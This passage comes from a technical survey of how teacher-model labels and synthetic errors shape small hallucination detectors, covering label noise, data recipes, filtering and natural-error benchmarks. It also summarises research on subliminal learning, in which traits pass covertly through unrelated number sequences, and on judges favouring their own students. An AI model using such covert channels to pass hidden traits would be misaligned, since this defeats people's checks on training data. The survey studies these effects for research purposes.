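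One-sided mistakes move the boundary but don't change how the claims are ranked, because *q* still rises with *p*. A developer can therefore correct for them by using a few hundred reliably labelled examples to choose a new cut-off.

Mistakes that fall mainly on one kind of claim are much harder to correct. Suppose 260 of the 1,160 unsupported claims add a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention, and all 160 wrong labels are among them. The teacher has then labelled 62% of these claims "supported". A detector that recognises this kind of claim learns to accept it as supported, even in obvious cases, and misses 22% of all the unsupported claims. The other labels are correct, so a cut-off high enough to catch the added details would be too strict for everything else. More data from the same teacher would only make the detector more certain that these claims are supported.

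*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this limit. When a student is trained on a teacher's single best guess for each item, the correct label must be more common within each true class than any one wrong label by a certain margin. The same condition applies to the teacher. Claims with added details would fail it, since only 38% of them are labeled correctly, although the theorem is about whole classes, not kinds of claim within a class. The paper proposes giving the student the teacher's two best guesses, which removes the need for a margin. This would not help when there are only two labels, because the two best guesses would always be the same pair.

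The label experiments by Gekhman and colleagues allow a rough comparison of systematic and random label errors. The errors in Falsesum's labels are systematic, and replacing those labels with the teacher's raised ROC-AUC by 4.5 points. A similar amount of random error in the labels on ordinary model summaries lowered it by only 0.9 points. For T5-base, a much smaller student, the corresponding figures were 5.4 and 2.8 points. The systematic errors seem to have done more damage, although the texts differ and the teacher's labels also contain mistakes. Random errors also lowered the smaller student's score more than the larger one's.

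### Labels on other models' text

FLAN-PaLM, the teacher used by Gekhman and colleagues, also erred mostly by labelling unsupported summaries as supported. If its mistakes were evenly spread and occurred at the rates found in the human-checked sample, a detector trained on its labels would have an effective cut-off of about 0.41, almost the same as for GPT-4's inference claims. The researchers scored their detectors by ROC-AUC, which can't reveal a shift in the cut-off because it depends only on how the claims are ranked.

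In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) built on these labels to train a detector that checks sentences while a model is still writing them. They took summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labelled unsupported and asked GPT-4 to mark the first unsupported phrase in each. They then labelled versions of the text that stopped before that phrase as supported, and versions that included the whole phrase as unsupported.

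With this method, one misplaced mark gives several examples the wrong label. In one printed example, the summary says Pope Francis "has been sworn in as the new Pope of Argentina", and GPT-4 marked "Pope of Argentina". The printed part of the article says only that he was elected. A strict reader might therefore have started the mark at "sworn in", which would have made four more of the shortened versions unsupported. If FLAN-PaLM misses an error, every version that contains it counts as supported.

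Even so, training raised the detector's F1 for unsupported text from 27.5 to 47.6 on unfinished sentences from RAGTruth's summaries, where people had marked the errors. The researchers then examined 60 of its remaining mistakes. They blamed shallow cues in the wording or structure for 10 of the 30 unsupported texts it had passed, and found that 13 of the 30 supported texts it had flagged required an inference it had missed. GPT-4's labels may have taught it some of these mistakes, but inference models often make them anyway, and the analysis doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have misjudged the same texts.

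*When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), by Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, directly checks a teacher's marks against people's. It presents PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages built in much the same way as the SmurfCat team's data for the 2025 contest, with GPT-4o marking the hallucinated words in other models' answers. Three people independently marked 100 of the English answers. Agreement, measured as the number of characters both sides marked divided by the number at least one side marked, averaged 76.8% between pairs of people and 71.0% between GPT-4o and the three people's combined marks.

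GPT-4o therefore seems to do nearly as well as another person would. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the combined marks include everything any of the three people marked. The overlap also doesn't show whether GPT-4o tends to mark too much or too little.

Some of a teacher model's disagreements with human annotators aren't mistakes. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a manual check of 216 annotations by language models. The ones the researchers judged correct overlapped with human annotations by only 24% on a strict measure and 51% on a looser one. Counting every mismatch as a teacher's error would greatly overstate the number of errors.

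### Do students repeat their teachers' errors?

Students outperform their teachers fairly often, and a student that does so can't have copied all of its teacher's mistakes. The 11-billion-parameter detector that Gekhman and colleagues trained beat its teacher, FLAN-PaLM, on all five test sets, with an average ROC-AUC of 87.8 compared with 84.9, even though FLAN-PaLM is about 50 times larger.

That student had also trained on ANLI, a set of human-written inference examples, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. A version trained only on 100,000 of the teacher's labels scored 85.2, about level with the teacher. A student can beat its teacher because it learns the pattern behind most of the labels and ignores scattered exceptions. It also trains for a single task, on the kind of text it will be tested on.

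Models trained to grade chatbot answers give similar evidence. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts. The largest, with 33 billion parameters, was more consistent than GPT-4, and the paper reports that a trained judge can beat GPT-4 on two benchmarks.

A student can also lean in a different direction from its teacher. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimates how lenient judges are when they mark answers right or wrong. It assumes that a judge gives the correct verdict on some share of the answers and calls a fixed proportion of the rest "correct", whether or not they are. For GPT-4, these figures were 87% and 69%, so it leaned towards "correct". For the smallest JudgeLM, with 7 billion parameters, they were 68% and 19%, so it leaned towards "incorrect".

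Under that model, GPT-4 would accept 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and reject 4% of right ones. JudgeLM-7B would accept 6% of wrong answers and reject 26% of right ones. Most of JudgeLM's errors would therefore be rejections of right answers, a mistake that GPT-4, its teacher, would seldom make. The mismatch may arise because JudgeLM learned to compare pairs of answers rather than grade single ones.

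PsiloQA allows a rough check of whether a factuality detector agrees more with its teacher or with people. GPT-4o marked both the training and test answers, so a detector's score on the test measures its agreement with GPT-4o. Across 14 languages, a small multilingual detector trained on the data averaged 62% overlap with GPT-4o's marks on that test and 57% with people's marks on answers from the 2025 SemEval contest. Its overlap with GPT-4o was higher in nine languages and lower in five. The detector may have learned some of GPT-4o's habits, but the contest answers may also be harder to mark.

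The best evidence that a student can inherit a specific bias comes from comparing students trained by different teachers. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Mistral model separately on judgements by GPT-4 and by GPT-3.5. Both teachers gave a verdict and written feedback on the same pairs of answers. The researchers then tested the students on pairs designed so that GPT-4's answer was the worse one, for example because it included factual errors.

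With one source of training pairs, GPT-4's student chose the better answer 18.2% of the time, and GPT-3.5's student 26.9%. With another source, the figures were 25.3% and 31.4%. Both students did far worse than chance, so the choice of teacher doesn't explain most of the failure. But GPT-4's student made more mistakes on GPT-4's text, even though it was more accurate on ordinary benchmarks.

The researchers repeated the experiment using only the training pairs on which both teachers had given the same verdict. GPT-4's student still did worse, by 5.0 points with one source and 7.3 with the other, so the written feedback must have carried some of the bias. The gap shrank only with the first source. With the second, it grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points, although Liu and colleagues say the gap was smaller than before.

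None of these studies compares the teacher's and the student's errors item by item. Such a comparison would need a control, because some items are hard for any model. If a teacher and a student each got 15% of the items wrong independently, the student would repeat 15% of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose it repeats 55% instead. If the same student trained on human labels for the same texts would repeat 40%, only about 15 percentage points of the overlap would be due to the teacher's labels.

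### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher might also pass on traits that nobody could find by checking its texts or labels. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported experiments on this effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model instructed to love cats continues sequences of random numbers, and a program discards outputs that contain anything but numbers. A second model trains on the remaining outputs and sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

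Cloud and colleagues found little sign of this transfer between unrelated models. Their theoretical explanation is that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output tends to make it more like the teacher in other respects too.

More recent work shows that the effect can cross between models but is usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase among those students. All the models are from the Pythia family, except in the last row, where one model in each pair is from the OLMo family.

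| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

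These results are for students trained on the teacher's text. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, the same model had no consistent advantage. A dataset of written examples doesn't contain those probabilities, so the table is the better guide to synthetic training data.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only about 13% without the prompt, compared with 9% before training. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so an adapter isn't always necessary.

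Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Filtering out every mention of an animal may therefore leave this part of the signal in place.

### Judges that favour their students

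Preference leakage is a teacher's bias toward its own student when the teacher acts as judge, whereas in subliminal learning the student acquires the teacher's preference. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each model's answers. The three models then judged the students against one another.

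Their score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If the teacher gives the student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the teacher's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The researchers average this gain over both students in a pair. For students built on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama judge answers similarly, so neither favors its own student much.

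The score also fell when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, replacing the judges with closely related models from the same series lowered the score from 23.6% to 8.9%. Using more distantly related models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, lowered it to 2.8%.

Much of the leakage came from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning. In this experiment, removing the style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Leakage was also lower when the students learned from the teachers' choices between two given answers than when they learned from text the teachers wrote, with a score of 5.2% compared with 23.6%.

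The judges could hardly recognise their own students' answers. But a BERT classifier trained on examples identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. So a teacher can leave traces in another model's text that a small classifier can learn to detect.

### From generators to small detectors

Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern for most small detectors. Many of them are encoders such as BERT or RoBERTa, which label text but don't generate it. In the subliminal learning experiments, the student learned to predict the teacher's next token, whereas an encoder trained on GPT-4's claims learns only which texts go with which label. A fondness for cats in GPT-4 can therefore affect the encoder's verdicts only if it also affects the labels or how the claims in each class are worded. The encoder also differs from GPT-4 in architecture and starting weights,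 and the experiments found a much weaker effect when the teacher and student had different architectures.

A detector built from the same model as its teacher seems more likely to inherit the teacher's mistakes. *HalluPeer* used Qwen3-32B both to write the errors and to detect them. Detectors that learn to write explanations are also more exposed, because they imitate much more of the teacher's text. *FaithLens* begins its training with explanations by a larger model. Liu and colleagues found bias in written feedback, which is a reason to test such a detector more carefully. None of the subliminal experiments measured errors in factuality judgements, so they don't show how large the risk is.

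Preference leakage is more relevant to encoders, because BERT could detect traces of the teachers in text. But when a chatbot writes only the hallucinated examples, as in HaluEval, a detector trained on them would learn to treat that chatbot's style as a sign of hallucination, whereas a judge affected by preference leakage would favour that style.

If GPT-4 labels answers from several models, including itself, and misses a larger share of the errors in its own answers, a detector trained on those labels may learn to favour GPT-4's answers too. A developer can check for this by having people label a few hundred answers from each model, then comparing the share of errors GPT-4 missed in its own answers with the share it missed in the others.

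## Changes to the data recipe and what they did to detectors

A developer who suspects a bias in the training data can change the recipe to remove it, which also tests the bias's effect. If the detector improves, the bias was probably harming its performance.

This reasoning is limited because most changes alter several things at once. Some also leave most of the bias in place, so a failed remedy doesn't show that the bias was harmless. Results also depend on the test data, because removing a shortcut lowers the score on test items that still contain it, as in the marker experiment by Clark and colleagues.

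| Change to the recipe | Mainly meant to fix |
|---|---|
| Telling the teacher to copy the style of the good examples | Style |
| Describing the wanted errors to the teacher | The mix of error types |
| Mixing several teachers | Style, and each teacher's favourite errors |
| Having one model write both classes | Style |
| Pairing one claim with different documents | Style, and examples that are too easy |
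| Filtering with a second model | Wrong labels, and sometimes examples that are too easy |

### Copying the style of the good examples

Xie and colleagues tried to make their teachers' hallucinated replies sound like the good replies in each dataset. To describe that style, they had Claude 3 Sonnet read the good replies in batches and list the features of each batch. They then pooled the lists, split the pool into new batches and had a model merge the features in each, repeating this until only a handful remained. The final lists have six features for OpenDialKG, eight for ReDial and seven for SalesBot. ReDial's list includes a casual tone, replies of one or a few sentences, positive language and words such as "oh" and "yep".

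The list goes into the teacher's prompt after a description and an example of the error. The teacher has to follow the list as a writing guideline, except where it conflicts with the error. Such conflicts must be common, because the lists cover more than style. For example, OpenDialKG's list includes a requirement that replies be relevant to the conversation, which the teacher can't meet when it has to write an irrelevant reply.

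To see whether the prompt worked, the researchers averaged three measures of the distance between the good and the hallucinated replies. One compares word frequencies, and the other two compare the replies' positions in a space that represents meaning. The average distance fell by 7% to 12%, from 0.291 to 0.256 on OpenDialKG, from 0.227 to 0.201 on ReDial and from 0.427 to 0.398 on SalesBot. Some of the remaining distance is to be expected, since a nonsensical reply ought to differ in meaning from a good one.

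The researchers then trained detectors with and without the style list and tested them on both kinds of text. These are the F1 scores averaged over the three datasets:

| Training data | Tests with the style list | Tests without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the style list | 0.938 | 0.940 |
| Without it | 0.930 | 0.956 |

Each kind of detector did best on its own kind of text. Training with the style list raised scores by 0.007 to 0.010, depending on the dataset, on tests with the list, but lowered them by 0.002 to 0.031 on the other tests. Xie and colleagues take the gains as a sign of better training data, but the losses count against that interpretation.

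The list made the hallucinations sound more like the good replies, so detectors trained without it should have done much worse if they relied heavily on the teachers' style. They ended up less than a point behind. Either the detectors made little use of style, or the list removed too little of it to matter. The second explanation is plausible because the distances changed only slightly.

The list was also meant to help detectors handle text from other teachers, but the version without it did better on such text, with an F1 of 0.867 against 0.846. The list probably did no harm, because if each kind of detector was tested on its own kind of text, the tests without the list were also easier. The list seems to have made no difference to transfer, since F1 fell by similar amounts from familiar to unfamiliar teachers, by 0.089 without the list (from 0.956) and by 0.092 with it (from 0.938).

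Xie and colleagues do report that detectors trained with the list did better on other conversations, scoring 0.867 against 0.824 for those trained without it. This looks like a mistake in the summary table, because the 0.867 covers all errors while the 0.824 is the average for entity errors alone. In their detailed results, the detectors trained without the list average 0.889 and score higher on all six combinations of training and test dataset.

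Describing the errors to the teacher mattered much more. On tests made with those descriptions, detectors averaged 0.938 if their training data was also made with them and 0.856 if it wasn't. On tests made without the descriptions, detectors trained with them scored only 0.017 lower than those trained without them. The detectors therefore learned something from the described errors that they didn't learn from the errors the teachers chose themselves. But the tests contained the same three error types as the training data, so the result can't show how well those types match a real chatbot's errors.

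### Mixing teachers

Using several teachers should dilute the peculiarities of any one. Xie and colleagues made five mixtures from their six teachers, keeping the total number of examples the same as for a single teacher. Average F1 on text from unseen teachers rose from 0.846 to 0.878. Scores also varied less across these teachers, with the average standard deviation falling from 0.095 to 0.065. On text from the detectors' own teachers, F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.924, perhaps because each teacher now supplied only a half or a third of the examples.

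The log-odds model may explain why this works. If a pet phrase occurs in 60% of one teacher's hallucinations and 2% of the good replies, its absence multiplies the odds that a reply is a hallucination by 0.40/0.98, or 0.41, which makes the reply look more trustworthy. If half of the hallucinations are replaced with ones by a second teacher that uses the phrase only 2% of the time, the phrase occurs in 31% of the hallucinations, and its absence multiplies the odds by 0.69/0.98, or 0.70. The detector is therefore less likely to pass another model's hallucination just because the phrase is missing.

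Not every mixture helped. The published scores allow the same correction for difficulty as before, comparing each mixture with the detectors trained on the unseen teachers' own text:

| Teachers in the mixture | F1 on unseen teachers | Transfer cost | Average transfer cost of the same teachers used singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Mixtral models | 0.927 | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| The larger model of each family | 0.937 | 0.023 | 0.049 |
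| The smaller model of each family | 0.841 | 0.075 | 0.135 |
| Both Claude 3 models | 0.870 | 0.077 | 0.059 |
| Both Llama 2 models | 0.819 | 0.107 | 0.152 |

Four of the five mixtures transferred better than the average of their individual teachers, and the average drop in performance shrank by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. But Claude 3 Sonnet alone, with a drop of 0.028, did better than three of the mixtures. Adding a poor teacher to a good one can make transfer worse, so a developer who can test several teachers might do as well by using only the best one.

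The gain also appeared with the five error types that a language model had proposed. For unseen teachers, F1 rose from 0.882 to 0.905 on ReDial and from 0.895 to 0.935 on SalesBot. On OpenDialKG, it was already close to 1.

Mixing data from several teachers even helped with an error type that was missing from the training data. On OpenDialKG, detectors trained without entity errors scored 0.451 on such errors when one teacher generated their training data and 0.762 when a mixture of teachers did. Perhaps this is because some teachers put wrong names into replies that were supposed to be irrelevant or nonsensical. On the two easier error types, however, detectors trained on mixtures did slightly worse than those trained on data from a single teacher.

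This is fairly good evidence that a single teacher's peculiarities do harm, though it can't separate the effect of the teacher's style from that of its choice of errors. Mixing teachers also doesn't remove habits they all share, so the result doesn't show whether those habits do harm. On other conversations, the mixtures scored 0.858 and the single teachers 0.867. The good replies in the training data still came from a single dataset.

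### One writer for both classes

If GPT-4 writes both the supported and unsupported replies, a detector should not be able to tell them apart by GPT-4's general style. Zhang and colleagues trained T5-base, a model with 223 million parameters, on GPT-4's paired rewrites of 2,000 replies from a simulated chatbot. They tested it on 312 chatbot replies that people had labelled. For comparison, they trained the same model on two older datasets, HaluEval and FADE, in which people wrote the supported replies.

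The detector trained on the rewrites had an F1 of 0.762, compared with 0.702 for HaluEval and 0.625 for FADE. On a second benchmark that uses three labels instead of two, it scored 0.473, only slightly better than the 0.459 of an earlier synthetic method.

The gain over HaluEval fits the idea that a mismatch of writers does harm, but there are other explanations. GPT-4 had also played the chatbot, so the rewrites resembled the test replies more than HaluEval's human text did. Their mix of errors was also closer to the chatbot's. Adding an unverifiable attribute to something accounted for 54% of the patterns in the chatbot's real hallucinations, 53% in the rewrites, 44% in HaluEval and 16% in FADE. GPT-4 came this close without a list of error types in its prompt, but it missed much of the variety, since 31% of the real patterns fitted none of the researchers' named categories, compared with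 5% in the rewrites.

An ablation, in which the researchers replaced one class at a time with the chatbot's original replies, looks at first like a cleaner test. The table combines its results with their hand check of 100 replies of each kind:

| Supported class | Unsupported class | Share of each class that was really faithful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrites | Hallucinated rewrites | 51% and 5% | 0.762 |
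| Original replies | Hallucinated rewrites | 41% and 5% | 0.683 |
| Faithful rewrites | Original replies | 51% and 41% | 0.509 |

GPT-4 wrote everything in all three versions, so a mismatch between writers can't explain the falling scores. The scores fell as the labels became less accurate. In the last version, the two classes contained nearly the same share of faithful replies, which left the detector with almost nothing to learn. The ablation is therefore evidence that wrong labels do harm, but it provides little evidence about the effects of style.

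Recent recipes also use a single writer, but not always to keep the detector from learning the teacher's habits. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) pairs a small detector for image descriptions with a much larger one. The larger model, which has 397 billion parameters, takes an image and its caption and writes a faithful description, an altered copy, and a list of the altered phrases. The researchers mix these examples with real ones at a ratio of 0.5. They argue that the small detector learns "what generator-style hallucinations look like" rather than how the larger model scores each word. They want the two detectors to make different mistakes so that combining them is worthwhile.

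### The same claim with different documents

Even a single writer can leave clues, because a model may word its faithful and hallucinated sentences differently. *MiniCheck* describes a stricter method that keeps the claim and changes the document. One example starts from a Wikipedia sentence about a migrant caravan, stating that over 5,000 people were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000.

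1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, here the number of people and the capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one gives the original figure of 1,500 and the other describes a renovation that doubled it.
3. GPT-4 turns all the sentences into a short news article without stating the conclusions. This article supports the claim.
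4. GPT-4 writes more articles, each with one of the sentences left out. An article without the renovation no longer supports the claim.
5. The researchers pair each article with the full claim and with shorter claims that contain only some of its facts. The article without the renovation still supports the number of people, for example.

The paper prints four of these articles. Two support the short claim about the capacity and two don't, so a classifier that saw only that claim could do no better than chance. Article length is also a weak clue to the label, with a median of 182 words for supporting articles and 171 for the others.

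The wording of the full claim is more informative, because only one of the four articles supports it. A claim with more facts has more ways to fail. Take an original claim with *n* facts, and so 2*n* sentences. There is one complete article and there are 2*n* with a sentence missing. A claim that contains *k* of the facts lacks support in

$$\frac{2k}{2n+1}$$

of them. For an original claim with three facts, that is 29% for claims with one fact, 57% for two and 86% for three. A detector could therefore learn that long claims tend to be unsupported. Real claims with more facts are probably wrong more often as well, but these percentages come from the recipe. Filtering and sampling change them, and a claim-only test on the finished data would show how much of the clue is left.

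The other half of the data starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a third of an article in one sentence, and the researchers delete the sentences of that passage one at a time. GPT-4 then judges whether the remaining text still supports each fact in the summary. The sources are more realistic, but the labels depend on GPT-4's judgement. When three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each half, they agreed with 80% of the labels in the first half and 78% in the second. Their individual judgements matched the final consensus 85% of the time in the first half and 88% in the second.

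A simpler version of the recipe shows that it isn't enough to pair each claim with one article that supports it and one that doesn't fully support it. For each of 3,500 claims, GPT-4 wrote a supporting article and then edited it so that it no longer fully supported the claim. Every claim appears once with each label, so a detector can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. Yet the detector trained on this data did poorly on held-out examples from the full recipe. Those examples favour detectors trained on similar data, but detectors trained on only one half of the full data also beat all the other detectors on the other half. Having to combine evidence from several sentences seems to have helped by making the examples harder.

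Removing both halves from the training data lowered average balanced accuracy on natural errors by 14.8 points, or by 6.0 points when the researchers tuned the cut-off for each dataset.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FactCG* that the claims in the second half were still simpler than real ones. They had GPT-4o break each document into relations between pairs of things, then counted how many linked relations a detector would need to confirm a claim. One relation was enough for 71% of the synthetic claims, but for only 43% to 51% of the real model output in RAGTruth.

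They therefore had a program select chains of three or four linked relations. A language model wrote a claim covering each chain, then removed one of the relations from the document to create the unsupported version. Each of the 1,034 claims appears once as supported and once as unsupported. The researchers added these examples, along with about 14,600 made from question-answering datasets, to the *MiniCheck* data. Average balanced accuracy rose for all three base models, by 1.3, 1.9 and 3.1 points. Each result comes from a single run, and some of the gain may come from having more data.

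Lei and colleagues point out that no language model judges their labels, so a model's poor judgement can't limit the detector. But the labels do depend on the deletion working. In *MiniCheck*, 53% of the articles written without one of the sentences still supported the claim, according to GPT-4's checks. Deleting a specific relation is more precise and probably fails less often, but some of the unsupported examples are likely to be mislabelled.

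They also tested whether the detectors can detect missing evidence. They took Wikipedia claims for which people had marked the necessary sentences and deleted some of those sentences. Of the claims it had accepted with the full document, the DeBERTa detector trained on the *MiniCheck* data alone rejected 38% after the deletion, and the one trained with the new data rejected 45%. For the RoBERTa detectors, the figure rose from 34% to 54%, but only because the new detector accepted fewer claims to begin with, about 45% instead of 71%. Each RoBERTa detector accepted the claim with the full document and rejected it after the deletion in 24.4% of all cases.

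Even when trained on data designed to make them use the document, the DeBERTa detectors accepted more than half of these claims after a necessary sentence was removed from the document. They may be accepting claims that match the document's topic and most of its details, which would be another shortcut that a claim-only test can't detect.

### Filtering with a second model

Filtering is the most direct remedy for wrong labels. A second model judges every example, and the developer discards those where it disagrees with the label. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that the second model judges 85% of the claims correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the label errors. The share of wrong labels among the remaining examples is

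$$\frac{0.10\times0.15}{0.10\times0.15+0.90\times0.85}\approx 2\%$$

The filter also discards every correctly labelled example that the second model misclassifies, which amounts to 13.5% of the original data. Those are probably the hard examples, which a detector most needs in its training data.

The filter works less well if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the teacher. If it agrees with half of the teacher's wrong labels, about 6% of the remaining labels are wrong. Both models make these mistakes, so the errors are likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of claim, which is the more harmful pattern.

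The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work. In *HAD* (2025), GPT-4o inserts the errors and then checks the results against a list of criteria, and 82.3% pass. This check can catch obvious mistakes, such as an example with the wrong kind of error. But if GPT-4o mistakes a harmless rewording for an error when writing an example, it may well make the same mistake when checking it. *HalluPeer* also uses the same model to write and check the errors. Its cross-teacher test replaced the writer and the checker together, so their effects can't be separated.

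One way to reduce this risk is to give the checker an easier question than the detector will face. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 checks only whether the other sentence of the pair and the remaining facts support the fact in question, so it doesn't have to read the whole article. This check rejected 53% of the articles meant to be unsupportive because they still supported the claim. Without it, those articles would have had the wrong label. Two earlier checks rejected only 6% and 5%.

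*FaithLens* has the most informative ablation of filters. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think reads each example from existing datasets, many of them synthetic, and writes its reasoning, an explanation and a label. The first filter discards the example if that label differs from the original. The second keeps an explanation only if it makes the student model more confident in the correct label. The third groups similar examples, picks a typical one from each group, and keeps a candidate example only if showing it to the student helps with at least half of the typical ones. Together the filters reduced the data from 52,000 to 28,000 examples.

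| Version | Average F1 over 12 tasks | Standard deviation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All filters | 86.4 | 4.6 |
| No label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 6.7 |

The detector improved by 5.2 points using about half the data, and the label filter made the largest difference. That gain may not carry over to a detector that only outputs a label. *FaithLens* also learns to write the reasoning, and when the teacher labels an example incorrectly, its reasoning supports the wrong answer. The filter therefore removes faulty reasoning as well as wrong labels.

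The third filter, for diversity, is there partly to offset a possible side effect of the first. The researchers warn that filtering for correct labels can keep too many easy examples and concentrate the data on certain tasks and error patterns. Removing the diversity filter made scores much less even across tasks, which supports the warning. Removing both filters would help to show how much of that unevenness comes from the label filter.

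Some developers filter in the opposite direction, to get harder data. For one of their question-answering sources, Lei and colleagues discarded the examples that an existing inference model got right. This favours mislabelled examples, because a model that judges the claim correctly will appear to get them wrong. With the same figures as before, 10% wrong labels and a model that is right 85% of the time, the share of wrong labels among the examples kept would be

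$$\frac{0.10\times0.85}{0.10\times0.85+0.90\times0.15}\approx 39\%$$

The SmurfCat team's filter removed examples with very high or very low similarity scores, but the scores came from a single model, so that model's systematic errors still affect the data.

A developer can check any of these filters by having people label samples of both the discarded and the kept examples, sorted by type of error. If many of the discarded examples are correctly labelled claims that require an inference, the filter is making the data easier, even if it is also making the labels more accurate.

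## Detectors trained on synthetic errors, tested on natural ones

A change to the training data helps users only if the detector catches more natural errors or raises fewer false alarms. A test on natural errors measures this directly, so it matters more to a developer choosing a detector than any of the tests covered so far. It is less useful for finding the cause of a result, because natural and synthetic test sets differ in many ways.

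### How errors get into a benchmark

Belikova and Rykov sort detection benchmarks into three groups. For natural benchmarks, such as RAGTruth and the SHROOM contest data, researchers collect what models write during ordinary tasks and then look for errors. For semi-natural benchmarks, the models still make their own mistakes, but researchers set up conditions that make mistakes more likely. PsiloQA withholds the passage a model needs to answer the question, and HaluEval-Wild uses real user questions that models tend to answer incorrectly. Synthetic benchmarks, such as HaluEval, contain errors written on purpose.

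Natural benchmarks are closest to ordinary use, but researchers can't control the number or kind of errors they contain. Semi-natural benchmarks contain too many of the errors that their special conditions provoke, and synthetic benchmarks may reflect the procedure used to make them.

The grouping depends on where the errors come from, not who labelled them. In PsiloQA's test set, for example, GPT-4o marked the errors, so detectors score higher when they agree with GPT-4o. A test for teacher bias therefore needs natural errors labelled by people.

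Belikova and Rykov classify FAVA-Bench as a synthetic benchmark with injected errors, while *SHAM-Bench* describes it as about 1,000 model responses in which people marked the errors. The confusion may arise because the same project also made synthetic data to train a detector called FAVA.

### Early evidence from summaries and translations

Researchers noticed the gap between synthetic and natural errors before they began prompting large language models to write errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared real summarisation errors with two kinds of synthetic ones. They produced the first kind with Kryściński and colleagues' rules, which swap names, numbers and pronouns. For the second, they used a paraphrasing model to rewrite a reference summary and took its tenth-best output, assuming that low-ranked paraphrases would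 contain errors more often.

They sorted the errors by hand. In one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by the model BART, 60% of the errors added information that wasn't in the article. Only 14% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles contained an error, and most of those errors garbled an event described in the article, often because the model had merged several sentences into one. For example, one summary said that two boys from Delaware were in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were actually in hospital after a trip there. The rule-based data had hardly any errors like this except for swapped pronouns.

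Detectors trained on the synthetic data did poorly on the real errors. No large language model wrote that data, so such a model's style can't be the reason. Detectors trained on human-labelled errors from the BBC summaries didn't transfer to the CNN and Daily Mail summaries either, so the problem isn't confined to synthetic data.

Wrong labels may have contributed, because the rule-based recipe treats every reference summary as supported. The BBC summaries are the first sentences of the articles, and Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of them are noisy or contain something the rest of the article doesn't support. A detector trained on this data would learn to accept added information, which is the error BART made most often.

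Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) made a similar argument about machine translation research in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They criticised earlier studies for relying on artificial settings that amplify hallucination and for overlooking some common types, and they labelled more than 3,400 translations to provide a better basis for research.

Artificial errors can still be informative. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) altered source sentences until a translation model hallucinated, then measured how much each input word contributed to the output. A small detector built on the patterns they found also worked on natural hallucinations, and it beat larger classifiers on human-labelled translations from English to Chinese and from German to English. The translation model itself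 produced the induced hallucinations, so they are closer to semi-natural than to synthetic, and there was no teacher model whose biases the detector could learn.

### MiniCheck on human-labelled claims

*MiniCheck* provides the best evidence that a teacher's synthetic data can prepare a detector for natural errors. It combines ten datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of about 13,000 test claims with human labels. Recent models wrote the claims in nine datasets, and people wrote those in the tenth. The paper excludes HaluEval on the grounds that its deliberately written errors are unnatural.

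MiniCheck trained Flan-T5 on 14,000 items that GPT-4 helped build by varying the documents behind each claim, and on 21,000 human-written examples from the inference dataset ANLI. The detector's average balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 itself. AlignScore, the best earlier detector, scored 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with the new detector and $107 with GPT-4.

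Removing the synthetic data shows how much it contributed:

| Training data | Cut-off fixed at 0.5 | Cut-off tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI examples only | 59.9% | 69.1% |
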